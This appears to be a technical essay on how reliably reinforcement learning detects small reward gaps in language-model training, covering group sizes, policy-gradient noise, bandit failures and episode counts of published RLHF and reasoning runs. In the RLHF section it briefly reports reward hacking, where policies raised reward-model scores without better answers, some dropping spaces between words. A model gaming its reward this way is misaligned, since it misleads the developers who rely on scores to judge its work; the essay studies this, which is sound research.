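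Dynamic sampling confines learning to a narrow band of medium difficulty, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues, because very hard and very easy prompts rarely produce a mixed group. But the groups it discards would have had no effect in ordinary GRPO either.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts the filter greatly increases the average penalty on an incorrect answer but barely changes the average advantage of a correct one. The average penalty rises because the filter removes many incorrect answers whose advantage was zero. The advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, so this asymmetry alone does not favour one of two behaviours over the other.

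A different procedure, which keeps sampling the same prompt until it has both a success and a failure, does change how much each prompt counts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a formula for the average number of answers this requires, which works out to 3 at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and about 100 at 1%.

Choosing prompts that are likely to have pass rates near 50%, before generating any answers, can increase the information per generated episode. Suppose the detour lowers the odds of success by the same small percentage on every prompt. The gap on a prompt with pass rate p is then proportional to p(1 − p). The information per episode, measured as the squared gap divided by the variance, is also proportional to p(1 − p). If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a prompt with a 50% pass rate provides 1.5 times as much information per episode as the average prompt.

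Koyluoglu tested a method of this kind, which learns during training which levels of difficulty currently give mixed rewards. It removed between 55% and 96% of the unanimous groups, depending on how the batch was divided, and improved accuracy in seven of ten configurations. The share of unanimous groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy.

### What happened in training runs

Choi and colleagues split the variance of the policy gradient in the same way as the variance of returns. For a batch of B episodes with G answers per prompt and a fixed baseline,

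variance of g = (within-prompt part + G × between-prompt part) / B

The between-prompt part of the variance arises because different prompts push the model's parameters in different directions, even after averaging over all possible answers. Differences in difficulty don't contribute, because the baseline has already removed them. With B fixed, the variance is lowest at one answer per prompt.

To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 20 steps, using either one answer to each of B prompts or eight answers to each of B/8 prompts. Both versions used each prompt's pass rate on eight earlier answers as its baseline, so that baseline quality could not affect the comparison. They estimated the gradient's variance from running averages that the optimizer already keeps. Eight answers per prompt gave a higher variance at every step, and the difference was larger when the prompts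 came from several domains than when all were mathematical.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between two ways of dividing a batch. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, excluding those the model always or never solved. One pair of runs used 1,024 answers per update, either 8 for each of 128 prompts or 16 for each of 64. Another pair used 2,048, either 8 for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 128. Within each pair, accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose along similar curves, and the gradients had similar sizes. The team concluded that the relevant batch size in this range is the total number of answers, not the number of prompts.

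The two results are compatible. Choi and colleagues supplied the baseline from outside, so larger groups raised the variance without improving the baseline. In the runs of Li and colleagues, each group provided its own baseline, and moving from 8 to 16 answers reduced the loss from an eighth to a sixteenth. Suppose the between-prompt part of the variance is 1% of the within-prompt part. With fixed baselines, going from one answer to eight then raises the variance by 7%. With group averages, going from 8 to 16 leaves it unchanged, because the better baseline makes up for having fewer prompts. If the between-prompt part is instead 5% of the within-prompt part, the variance rises by 33% with fixed baselines and 21% with group averages. The 21% increase corresponds to gradients about 10% larger, which could be missed when comparing learning curves. Li and colleagues also counted only the answers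 that passed a dynamic-sampling filter, so their comparison would not show whether larger groups reduced the number of answers generated.

Full training runs by Choi and colleagues show the same trade-off. With the same number of episodes per update, two answers per prompt, each serving as the other's baseline, did about as well as DAPO did with eight. The average benchmark scores were 56.4 and 56.8 for a Qwen model, and 48.3 and 48.0 for an OLMo model. The additional prompts apparently made up for a much worse baseline. Two answers per prompt with the predicted baseline did better than either, scoring 58.1 for the Qwen model and 49.9 for the OLMo model.

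Larger groups can still produce a better model. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the group size (the number of answers per prompt), the number of prompts per batch and the number of updates in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. On problems of moderate difficulty, with the batch size fixed, the best group size increased with the number of updates. Varying the group size changed the validation reward by 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for varying the number of prompts. On hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, and the best allocation followed a less regular pattern.

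Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems. An update that helps with some problems can make the model worse at others, and they argue that larger groups of answers spread progress more evenly. These runs also went through a fixed set of a few thousand problems many times, so putting more prompts in each batch added no new problems in the long run. When problems cannot be repeated, Cheng and colleagues suggest including more of them in each batch.

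The best split between prompts and answers may also depend on how the trainer chooses prompts. With 128 episodes per update and random prompts, Koyluoglu obtained 41.6% accuracy from 4 prompts with 32 answers each and 40.9% from 32 prompts with 4 answers each. When the trainer selected prompts likely to give mixed rewards, accuracy was 42.5% with 4 prompts and 42.9% with 32. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

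## Does a policy in training behave like a statistical test?

Training resembles a statistical test in that its chance of moving a behaviour in the right direction depends on the reward gap divided by its standard error, the same ratio a test uses. Unlike a test, training changes the source of its own data, because each update to the policy (the model's probabilities for its possible answers) affects which answers the model produces next. An early error due to chance can therefore affect the later data that might have corrected it.

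### Push and noise

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, θ, the log-odds of taking the detour:

θ = log(q/(1 − q))

At θ = 0 the detour appears in half of all episodes, at −1.1 in a quarter and at −4.6 in 1%. For this policy ∇ log π, the direction that makes an answer more likely, is a single number: 1 − q for an answer with the detour and −q for a direct one. Each episode therefore changes θ by

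η × advantage × (1 − q) if it contains the detour

η × advantage × (−q) if it does not

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the running example, with q at 0.25 and pass rates of 55% and 60%, a correct answer with the detour raises θ by 0.31η and an incorrect one lowers it by 0.44η. A correct direct answer lowers θ by 0.10η and an incorrect one raises it by 0.15η. These changes nearly cancel, and the average episode lowers θ by only 0.009η.

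In general, the average advantage is −(1 − q)δ for the share q of episodes with the detour and +qδ for the others, so the average change per episode is

η[−q(1 − q)²δ − q²(1 − q)δ] = −ηq(1 − q)δ

Single episodes scatter widely around this average because returns have a standard deviation of σ. The squared change is about η²σ²(1 − q)² with the detour and η²σ²q² without it, and weighting the two by their frequencies gives a variance of η²σ²q(1 − q). Over N independent episodes the average changes add up, and so do the variances. As long as q stays roughly constant,

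systematic push against the detour = ηNq(1 − q)δ

typical random movement = ησ√(Nq(1 − q))

The learning rate cancels out of the ratio of the first to the second, leaving δ√(q(1 − q)N)/σ. This is the gap measured in standard errors, the test statistic that the sample-size formula is based on.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) obtains the same push and noise for two bandit arms in continuous time. Its policy has a separate parameter for each arm, so the log-odds move twice as fast, but this doubles both the push and the noise. If the arms have different variances, the noise term still matches the standard error of the difference between two averages.

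### No cutoff, only better or worse odds

*Small steps no more* (2025), a study of policy gradients on bandits, shows that the expected step favours the better of two arms whenever their average rewards differ, however slightly. The size of this bias is proportional to the gap, so reducing the gap from one point to a hundredth of a point makes it a hundred times weaker but doesn't remove it. The random movement stays the same size, so as the gap shrinks, chance has more influence on which way a single run goes.

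Setting the ratio to one gives the lenient criterion:

N = σ²/(q(1 − q)δ²)

If a behaviour occurs in half of all episodes and the return variance is 0.25, this comes to 10,000 episodes for a one-point gap and a million for a tenth of a point. The table shows the probability that θ has moved the right way at different ratios, and the number of episodes each ratio requires for a one-point gap when the behaviour occurs in half of all episodes.

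| Push divided by noise | Probability of the right direction | Episodes for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 400 |
| 1 | 84% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 40,000 |
| 2.8 | 99.7% | 78,500 |

The last row uses the strict criterion, an 80% chance of passing a significance cutoff. Training applies no such cutoff, so the policy in that row moves in the right direction far more than 80% of the time. The detectable gap describes how reliable a single run is. At a ratio of 0.2, the detour becomes more common in 42% of runs even though it earns less, but the average over a thousand runs would clearly show the push against it.

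The lenient number of episodes also equals the variance of a single-episode gradient divided by the square of its mean. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) calculates this ratio exactly for a class of control problems and finds that it typically rises as the policy approaches the optimum. The ratio also rises in the one-parameter policy as the detour becomes rare.

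### Direction and distance

A gap can be easy to detect and still hardly change the behaviour. A one-point gap, an even split and a million episodes give a ratio of 10, so the direction is practically certain. With η at 0.001, the push would total 2.5 units of log-odds if it kept its initial strength, but it weakens during training, and the detour falls from 50% of episodes to about 13%. With η at 0.00001, the ratio is still 10, but θ moves by only 0.025 and the detour falls to 49.4%. If the gap is too small to detect, the push is smaller than the noise, so a low learning rate leaves the behaviour close to its initial frequency and a high one moves it mostly at random.

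Developers control how far the policy moves through the learning rate and often through a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually the model from which RL started. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. In the one-parameter case, it balances the push once θ has moved by δ/β. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001, a default of its training software. With this value, a one-point gap could move the log-odds by 10 units, so the penalty hardly restricts it. A gap of a tenth of a point could move them by one unit, taking the detour from 25% to 11%, and a gap of a hundredth of a point could only take it from 25% to 23%, however long the run. These limits assume that the penalty covers the whole answer; averaging it over tokens makes it weaker. The penalty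 also pulls random shifts back towards the reference model, while a low learning rate only slows them down.

### How an early shift persists

So far q has been treated as constant. When θ changes by a small amount, q changes by q(1 − q) times as much. If training moved the log-odds at a steady rate proportional to the gap, the frequency of the detour would follow

dq/dt = −k q(1 − q)δ

with k a constant. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types whose growth depends on their fitness. Change is fastest when both behaviours are common and slow when either is rare.

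An ordinary policy gradient, however, moves the log-odds in proportion to q(1 − q)δ rather than at a steady rate, because a rare behaviour supplies few comparisons. The frequency therefore changes in proportion to [q(1 − q)]²δ. The replicator equation describes a natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each step by the change in probabilities rather than in parameters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives both forms for GRPO. The natural gradient multiplies the expected update and the noise by the same factor, so for a given q and N, the chance of moving in the right direction is the same under both gradients.

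The difference matters when the better behaviour is rare, either from the start or through early bad luck. The table shows how many episodes the push alone needs to raise it to 50%, for a one-point gap and η = 0.01. The natural gradient's learning rate is set so that both methods move equally fast at 50%.

| Initial share of the better behaviour | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
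| 25% | 49,000 | 44,000 |
| 10% | 133,000 | 88,000 |
| 1% | 1.08 million | 184,000 |

Under an ordinary policy gradient, a random shift that makes the better behaviour rare can therefore last until training ends. The shift also makes later updates more likely to go in the wrong direction, because as the behaviour becomes rarer, the noise in the gradient shrinks more slowly than the average push towards that behaviour.

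Selection and random drift in population genetics provide a close parallel. A finite population of n individuals passes on a random sample of its genes, so a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance. If the variant has frequency p and relative disadvantage s, the ratio of selection to drift over T generations is about s√(Tnp(1 − p)). This is the same expression as before, with the total number of births, Tn, in place of N. But drift also eliminates variants, typically within on the order of n generations, so disadvantages much smaller than 1/n have little effect however long the process continues. Training differs because the probability of a behaviour never reaches exactly zero and developers can lower the learning rate to reduce random movement. Also, a gradient step changes parameters that many behaviours share, while offspring inherit a gene variant as a unit.

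### When bandit learners settle on the worse option

*Small steps no more* proves that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the best arm of a bandit with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. As an arm's probability approaches one, each further success adds less to its lead, so the learner keeps sampling at least one other arm. An earlier proof, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), required a learning rate below one millionth for two arms with rewards between −1 and 1 and a one-point gap. Both theorems cover training that never stops, and the newer one gives no limit on how long a particular run may favour a worse arm.

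In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues studied runs of finite length. They proved that with two arms, the learning rate has a sharp threshold, which is close to the gap itself when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The total reward lost to wrong choices grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes when the learning rate is below this threshold, but above it the loss grows much faster on some bandits because some runs stay with the worse arm for a very long time.

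They also simulated two arms that pay +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0, using 10,000 runs at each of four learning rates. This gap reaches one standard error after 400 episodes. The second column of the table, calculated from the formulas above, shows how far the log-odds would typically move in those episodes if q(1 − q) stayed at its initial value. The last three columns show the share of runs that had done worse than choosing at random.

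| Learning rate | Movement by the time the gap reaches one standard error | Failed after 5,000 episodes | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Equal to the gap | 2 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap | 4 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap | 10 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

A fixed test with 10,000 samples per arm would almost never be wrong here, since the gap would be about seven standard errors. At the highest learning rate, the policy gradient still fails in 15.5% of runs. The second column suggests why. In the one-parameter model, the push and the noise have both moved the policy by ησ²/δ when the lenient criterion is just met. If that movement is several units of log-odds, the policy has nearly abandoned one arm before there is enough reward data to tell which is better. Baudry and colleagues' threshold corresponds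 to a movement of about two units.

Baudry and colleagues conjecture that on difficult problems a measure of failure falls as t^(−Δ/η), where t is the number of episodes, Δ is the gap between the arms and η is the learning rate. The simulated failure rates roughly follow this pattern. When the learning rate equals the gap, doubling the number of episodes halves the failures. When it is five times the gap, halving them would take about 32 times as many episodes. The threshold for the learning rate therefore depends on the gap. A learning rate that suits a difference of ten points may be far too high for a difference of a hundredth of a point, and if the policy settles on one arm early by chance in the latter case, that choice may be practically permanent.

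More options make this worse. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) constructs a bandit with one best arm, a runner-up that is almost as good, and many much worse arms. Training quickly lowers the probabilities of the bad arms and raises those of the top two, but unequally. By the time the bad arms have almost no probability left, one of the top two has nearly all of it, and which one is largely chance. To avoid this, the learning rate must be at most on the order of the squared gap, so for a one-point gap the limit is nearer to 0.0001 than to 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof needs a number of arms that grows with the logarithm of the run's length, and Lattimore doubts that three arms would be enough. The analysis uses a continuous-time approximation of training. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore,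 2026) extends the positive result, but not the counterexample, to ordinary step-by-step training.

Jia and Ouyang seem to contradict this, since they guarantee good performance at learning rates proportional to the gap divided by the number of arms. But one term in their bound on lost reward grows exponentially with the number of arms, so with many arms and a tiny gap the bound is too loose to rule out failure in runs of realistic length. Simulations by Baudry and colleagues with ten arms, eight of them very poor, also suggest that chance determines which arm wins. Nearly all runs clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and 30% failed at the highest learning rate. A language model early in RL is similarly learning to avoid many bad answers at once. While it does, chance could decide between two acceptable ways of answering whose rewards differ only slightly.

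A policy trained with natural gradients can settle on the worse arm of a bandit forever. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, using a baseline of −1. Both arms then have a positive advantage, so whichever arm the learner chooses becomes more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended with the worse arm, in order of increasing step size. The rewards had no randomness, so all the noise came from the choice of arm combined with the bad baseline. In the one-parameter model, a baseline that is wrong by e similarly raises the noise variance from σ² to about σ² + e².

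A better baseline largely prevents this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a natural gradient converges to the best arm if the baseline is the policy's true expected reward. The variance of its steps remains unbounded, so the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing noise. The baselines in PPO and GRPO estimate this expected reward, so for language models the failure that Chung and colleagues observed is less of a concern than a learning rate that is too high for a small gap.

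### What a real network adds

For a small step, the learning rate η in the one-parameter model equals the configured learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of θ with respect to the network's weights. The gradient matters because the log-odds of the detour, θ, depend on many weights rather than on a single parameter. Xie and colleagues use a configured rate of one millionth, but without the length of that gradient we can't tell how fast a particular behaviour can change, or whether η is above the threshold for a given gap.

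The smallest detectable gap depends on how much of the learning is shared across prompts. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses a model in which each training problem has its own parameter and all problems also share one. With M problems, each separate parameter receives 1/M of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. If one shared tendency controls the detour everywhere, every episode contributes to the same comparison, as the sample-size formula assumes. If the network learns about the detour separately for 100 equally common kinds of prompt, each kind has only a hundredth of the episodes, and its smallest detectable gap is ten times as large.

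A shared direction can accumulate noise as well as evidence. Ding studied training without reference answers, where the model's own majority vote determines the reward. In this setting, a small random preference shared by all problems can grow until the model gives the same answer to everything. Removing the shared direction from a small network prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ordinary RLVR uses an external checker, which doesn't reward an answer for being popular, so the same feedback need not arise there. Sharing can also cause systematic side effects. If learning algebra makes detours more likely, more episodes won't average that effect away. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence to the best arm for bandits whose arms share features, but only under certain conditions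 on those features.

Behaviours that tend to occur together also share credit. Suppose the detour by itself lowers the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points, but 30% of answers with the detour include a check of the result, compared with 20% of direct answers. If checking raises the pass rate by five points, the extra checking gives answers with the detour a half-point advantage. Their pass rate is then 0.4 points higher overall, so training makes the detour more common. A baseline for each prompt does not correct this, because the association exists among answers to the same prompt. Training can separate the two behaviours only if the network can adjust one without the other and enough of the sampled answers contain just one of them.

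Adaptive optimizers affect how far a policy moves more than whether it moves in the right direction. Adam, the optimizer that Xie and colleagues use, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, that size is essentially the size of the noise, so the average step for a single parameter is the learning rate times the push-to-noise ratio of one batch. Over many updates, the overall ratio is the same as without Adam, so the probability of moving the right way hardly changes. Rare behaviours recover faster, because the push now scales with √(q(1 − q)) instead of q(1 − q). In a network, noise from unrelated behaviours also increases the typical gradient size of shared parameters, which shrinks the step that a small reward gap can cause.

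Experiments on small language models support the comparison with bandits when the gap is large. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, with one answer per round and no baseline. In five repeated runs of a LLaMA model, the pass rate on that problem rose from about 10% to 100% in around 200 rounds. The runs took different paths before they converged, and their accuracy on a separate set of test problems varied by about ten percentage points, so chance still affected what else the model learned.

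Two other results fit the one-parameter model less well. Subtracting 1 from every reward should leave the average push unchanged, but when Hu and colleagues replaced rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1, training diverged and test accuracy fell sharply. Noise may be part of the reason, since at a pass rate of 10% the pushes have about nine times the variance under the second scheme. Penalising wrong answers may also shift probability to other wrong answers, and a language model has an enormous number of them. Chung and colleagues made the equivalent change in small bandits by raising the baseline, and learning became slower but safer.

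Xie and colleagues found that even the largest possible reward gap does not guarantee learning. They trained an OLMo model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Its pass rate on the training problems rose from 0% to 74% for GSM8K but stayed at 25% for MATH. The sample-size calculation estimates how reliably rewards indicate the better behaviour, but whether training can make that behaviour more common also depends on what the network can already do and how its parameters link one behaviour to another.

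## What reward gaps could published RLHF runs detect?

The RLHF runs with published episode counts sampled between about 100,000 and 1.8 million scored answers. For a behaviour that appears in half of all episodes, the smallest gap these runs could detect under the strict criterion is roughly 0.004 to 0.018 standard deviations of the reward, depending on the run. A gap of this size corresponds to people preferring the better of two answers less than 51% of the time.

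### Why the unit is the standard deviation

A checker's reward of 0 or 1 has an obvious meaning, but a reward model's score has no natural zero. Training on people's choices between pairs of answers fits the difference between the two scores, Δ, to the formula

probability that a person prefers the first answer = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

Only the difference between reward scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Two OpenAI teams therefore shifted their scores so that answers written by people averaged zero, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Without such a shift, average scores can differ widely between datasets. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues scored several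 public datasets with the same open reward model. The preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another.

In theory the formula fixes the size of a point, because Δ is the log odds that a person prefers the first answer, but reward models often stretch the scale. In the dataset with the negative scores, preferred answers averaged 4.18 points more than rejected ones. Taken literally, that gap means people would choose the preferred answer 98.5% of the time. Human judgements are rarely that uniform. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time.

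Dividing the gap δ by the standard deviation σ removes the dependence on scale, because multiplying every score by c multiplies both δ and σ by c. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, normalise scores for this reason before they compare reward models. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO programs for RLHF subtract a fixed mean from each score and divide by a fixed standard deviation, so the optimizer already works in roughly these units.

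Other transformations do change δ/σ. For Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model, Meta converted scores between 0 and 1 back to log odds before standardising them, which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation. Chang and colleagues point out that a single success among 16 answers then gets the same advantage whether it beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. When they trained a search agent without this division, its pass rate on held-out prompts was higher at every matched evaluation.

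The absolute spread of the scores still affects how fast a model learns. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their analysis uses exact gradients, so it covers how far training moves the model but not whether sampling noise moves it in the wrong direction.

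### Episode counts and limits

At an even split, the strict limit is 5.6/√N standard deviations and the lenient limit is 2/√N. Both formulas require only N, the total number of scored episodes.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using one million episodes each. They held out about 5% of their 123,169 posts, so each training post came up eight or nine times. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts from its customers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports training Llama 2-Chat for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 episodes, with one answer per prompt.

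Reasoning models often have a stage of this kind too. In the second RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, preference rewards appear only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, which at 512 answers per step contain 204,800 episodes. Not all of these had preference scores, because the steps also included reasoning problems scored by rules. The strict limit would be 0.0124 standard deviations if every episode had a preference score, and 0.0175 if half did.

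*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, starting with RLHF against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The main text gives a batch size of 128, eight answers per prompt and about 800 steps. If the batch size counts prompts, this comes to 819,200 episodes. The appendix lists a batch size of 256 and up to 900 steps, which would come to as many as 1.84 million episodes.

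The most recent run in the table uses a language model as the judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, trained a small Llama model under 41 different conditions, each with its own scoring instructions. Every run had 1,000 steps, with 128 answers per step (eight for each of 16 prompts).

| Run | Episodes per batch | Total episodes | Strict limit (standard deviations) | Lenient limit (standard deviations) |
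|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 256 or 512 | 1,000,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0020 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 512 | 256,000 | 0.0111 | 0.0040 |
| InstructGPT, behaviour in 1% of episodes | 512 | 256,000 | 0.0557 | 0.0199 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 512 | 102,400 to 204,800 | 0.0175 to 0.0124 | 0.0063 to 0.0044 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last 400 steps, 2025 | 512 | at most 204,800 | 0.0124 or more | 0.0044 or more |
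| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | 1,024 or 2,048 | 819,200 to 1,843,200 | 0.0062 to 0.0041 | 0.0022 to 0.0015 |
| Small Llama model with an AI judge, 2026 | 128 | 128,000 | 0.0157 | 0.0056 |

These limits apply when the trainer knows the expected score on each prompt. Estimating that score from a group average raises the limits by 3% for groups of 16 and 7% for groups of 8.

The largest total is 18 times the smallest, but the strict limits differ only by a factor of about four. How often a behaviour occurs can matter more than the choice of run. In the InstructGPT run, a behaviour present in 1% of episodes would have appeared about 2,560 times, and the smallest detectable gap for it is five times as large as for a behaviour present in half of them.

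Amazon's Rufus-Air model probably falls in the same range. Chang and colleagues trained it with RLHF on 75,815 prompts and released the version from iteration 29. Their reasoning and coding stages sampled 4,096 to 8,192 answers per step. If RLHF used batches of that size, 29 iterations would produce 119,000 to 238,000 episodes, which would give a strict limit of 0.016 to 0.011 standard deviations.

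### From standard deviations to preferences

To convert a limit into a preference rate, we need the spread of a reward model's scores. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the Reddit experiment with openly available models and again used a million episodes. The scores of their three reward models had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 points, in order of model size. For the largest, the strict limit is

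0.0056 × 1.91 ≈ 0.0107 points

and the logistic formula turns this into a preference rate of 50.27%. If 10,000 people each compared a summary of one kind with a summary of the other, about 5,027 would choose the better kind. For the other two reward models the rates are 50.19% and 50.23%.

With the same spread of 1.91 points, the InstructGPT limit corresponds to a preference rate of 50.5%, or 52.7% for a behaviour that appears in 1% of episodes. People would hardly notice differences this small. When Llama 2-Chat's labellers rated one answer only negligibly better or were unsure, the reward model trained for the task agreed with their choice about 55% of the time.

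Stronger preferences are much easier to detect. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. If two ways of summarising differed by this much, the gap would be 0.27 standard deviations of the smallest model's scores, and detecting it would take about 430 episodes, fewer than the 512 in one batch.

The conversion probably overstates the preferences. The reported standard deviations appear to cover summaries of many posts, so they include differences between posts that a good baseline removes. The spread among summaries of the same post would be smaller, and the preference rate would be even closer to 50%. Huang and colleagues also found that their reward models were poorly calibrated on validation data, so the actual preference rate for a given score difference did not match the formula's prediction.

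The AI judge in the sycophancy study scored answers from 1 to 5, and the trainer rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point on the original scale, the strict limit would be 0.0157 points, which is about how much the average would fall if one answer in 64 lost a full point. If the judge gives only whole numbers, a detour that makes every answer slightly worse lowers the average only when some answers become bad enough to get a lower score.

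### Finer than the human data

The million-episode run can detect preferences that could not be reliably detected from the human comparisons. Under the strict criterion, detecting a 50.27% preference directly would take about 270,000 comparisons between the two kinds of summary. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 92,858 comparisons, and in most of these the two summaries also differed in many other ways.

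Chance in these comparisons therefore causes errors in the reward model. Suppose a feature appears in half of all summaries, independently of everything else. Half of the pairs, about 46,400, then contain one summary with the feature and one without. Even if nothing else affected people's choices, an estimate of the feature's value from these pairs would have a standard error of 2/√46,400, or 0.009 points. The strict limit of the RL run is similar, at 0.008 to 0.011 points depending on the reward model, so RL could detect and reinforce a preference that the reward model learned only from chance in the human data. More episodes would provide stronger evidence that the reward model favours the feature, but no further evidence about what people prefer.

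Larger errors in the reward model can also make longer runs harmful. *DeepSeek-R1* limits preference rewards to the last 400 steps because more steps may lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in the answers. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained reached higher rewards than the others of that size, but GPT-3.5, as an outside judge, preferred the two models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries left out the spaces between words. In RLHF, developers therefore can't always lower the detectable gap by training for longer.

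### What the episode counts leave out

Optimizing several times on the same episodes adds no information about the gap. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so the optimizer processed one million episodes four times. The later passes reused the same answers and scores, so the observed gap and its standard error did not change. Counting these as four million independent episodes would wrongly halve the detectable gap, from 0.0056 to 0.0028 standard deviations. The extra passes can move the model further, but they amplify the effects of chance along with those of the true gap.

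Multiplying optimizer steps by batch size can also overcount episodes. InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat both used batches of 512, split into eight mini-batches of 64, with one optimizer step per mini-batch. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes therefore made up 500 batches but took 4,000 steps, and multiplying 4,000 by 512 would count every episode eight times.

Returning to the same prompt does add new samples, because the model writes a new answer each time. All 256,000 InstructGPT episodes therefore count, although they used only 31,000 prompts. The number of prompts matters for conclusions about other prompts. If the true gap varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, the strict limit for the average gap on new prompts would rise from 0.0111 to 0.0136.

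The return in these PPO runs also includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, and the divergence of their final 1.3-billion-parameter model was 18, so the penalty averaged 0.9 points. The penalty varies between answers, so it contributes to σ. It can also create a gap, because a detour that the original model would rarely write lowers the return even if the score stays the same.

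Other parts of post-training can add evidence or noise. Before PPO, Llama 2-Chat learned to imitate the highest-scoring of several answers sampled for each prompt. This selection also favours behaviours with higher scores, so the PPO episodes are only part of the evidence that shaped the model. The main InstructGPT models also trained on ordinary text during RL, with eight text examples for every episode. These examples changed the same parameters but provided no information about reward gaps.

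Finally, we can't tell from the episode counts which parts of a response can affect its score. For the reasoning models in *Nemotron-Cascade*, the reward model normally scored only the final summary. *DeepSeek-R1* also excluded the reasoning when scoring helpfulness, but scored the whole response for safety. When the reasoning isn't scored, a detour in it can affect the score only by changing the summary or preventing the model from finishing. Nemotron-Cascade had a limit of about 12,000 tokens during RLHF, and unfinished responses usually received low scores.

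## What reward gaps could published reasoning-model runs detect?

The longest reasoning runs with published settings sampled between 5 and 15 million answers. For a behaviour that appears in half of all episodes, a run of this size can detect a difference in pass rate as small as about 0.1 percentage points under the strict criterion. Most other documented runs were smaller, and the smallest differences they could detect range from about 0.25 to several percentage points.

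Reasoning models learn mostly from right-or-wrong scores, so we can measure the gap in percentage points of the pass rate instead of in standard deviations, as RLHF required. If σ is at its maximum of 0.5 and the samples are split evenly, the strict limit is 2.8/√N and the lenient limit is 1/√N.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

*DeepSeek-R1* gives every number the calculation needs. Training took 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions:

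10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes

The trainer generated answers in rounds of 8,192, split each round at random into 16 batches of 512, and trained on each batch once. A step means one policy update, so the run had 650 rounds. 650 rounds of 8,192 answers give the same total, which confirms that no answer is counted twice. The table shows the limits in percentage points for σ = 0.5.

| Part of the run | Episodes | Strict limit | Lenient limit | Strict limit, behaviour in 1% of episodes |
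|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 512 | 12.4 | 4.4 | – |
| One round of generation | 8,192 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 15.5 |
| First 1,000 steps | 512,000 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Whole run | 5,324,800 | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.61 |

(The last column has no entry for one step because only about five of the 512 answers would contain the behaviour, too few for the formula.)

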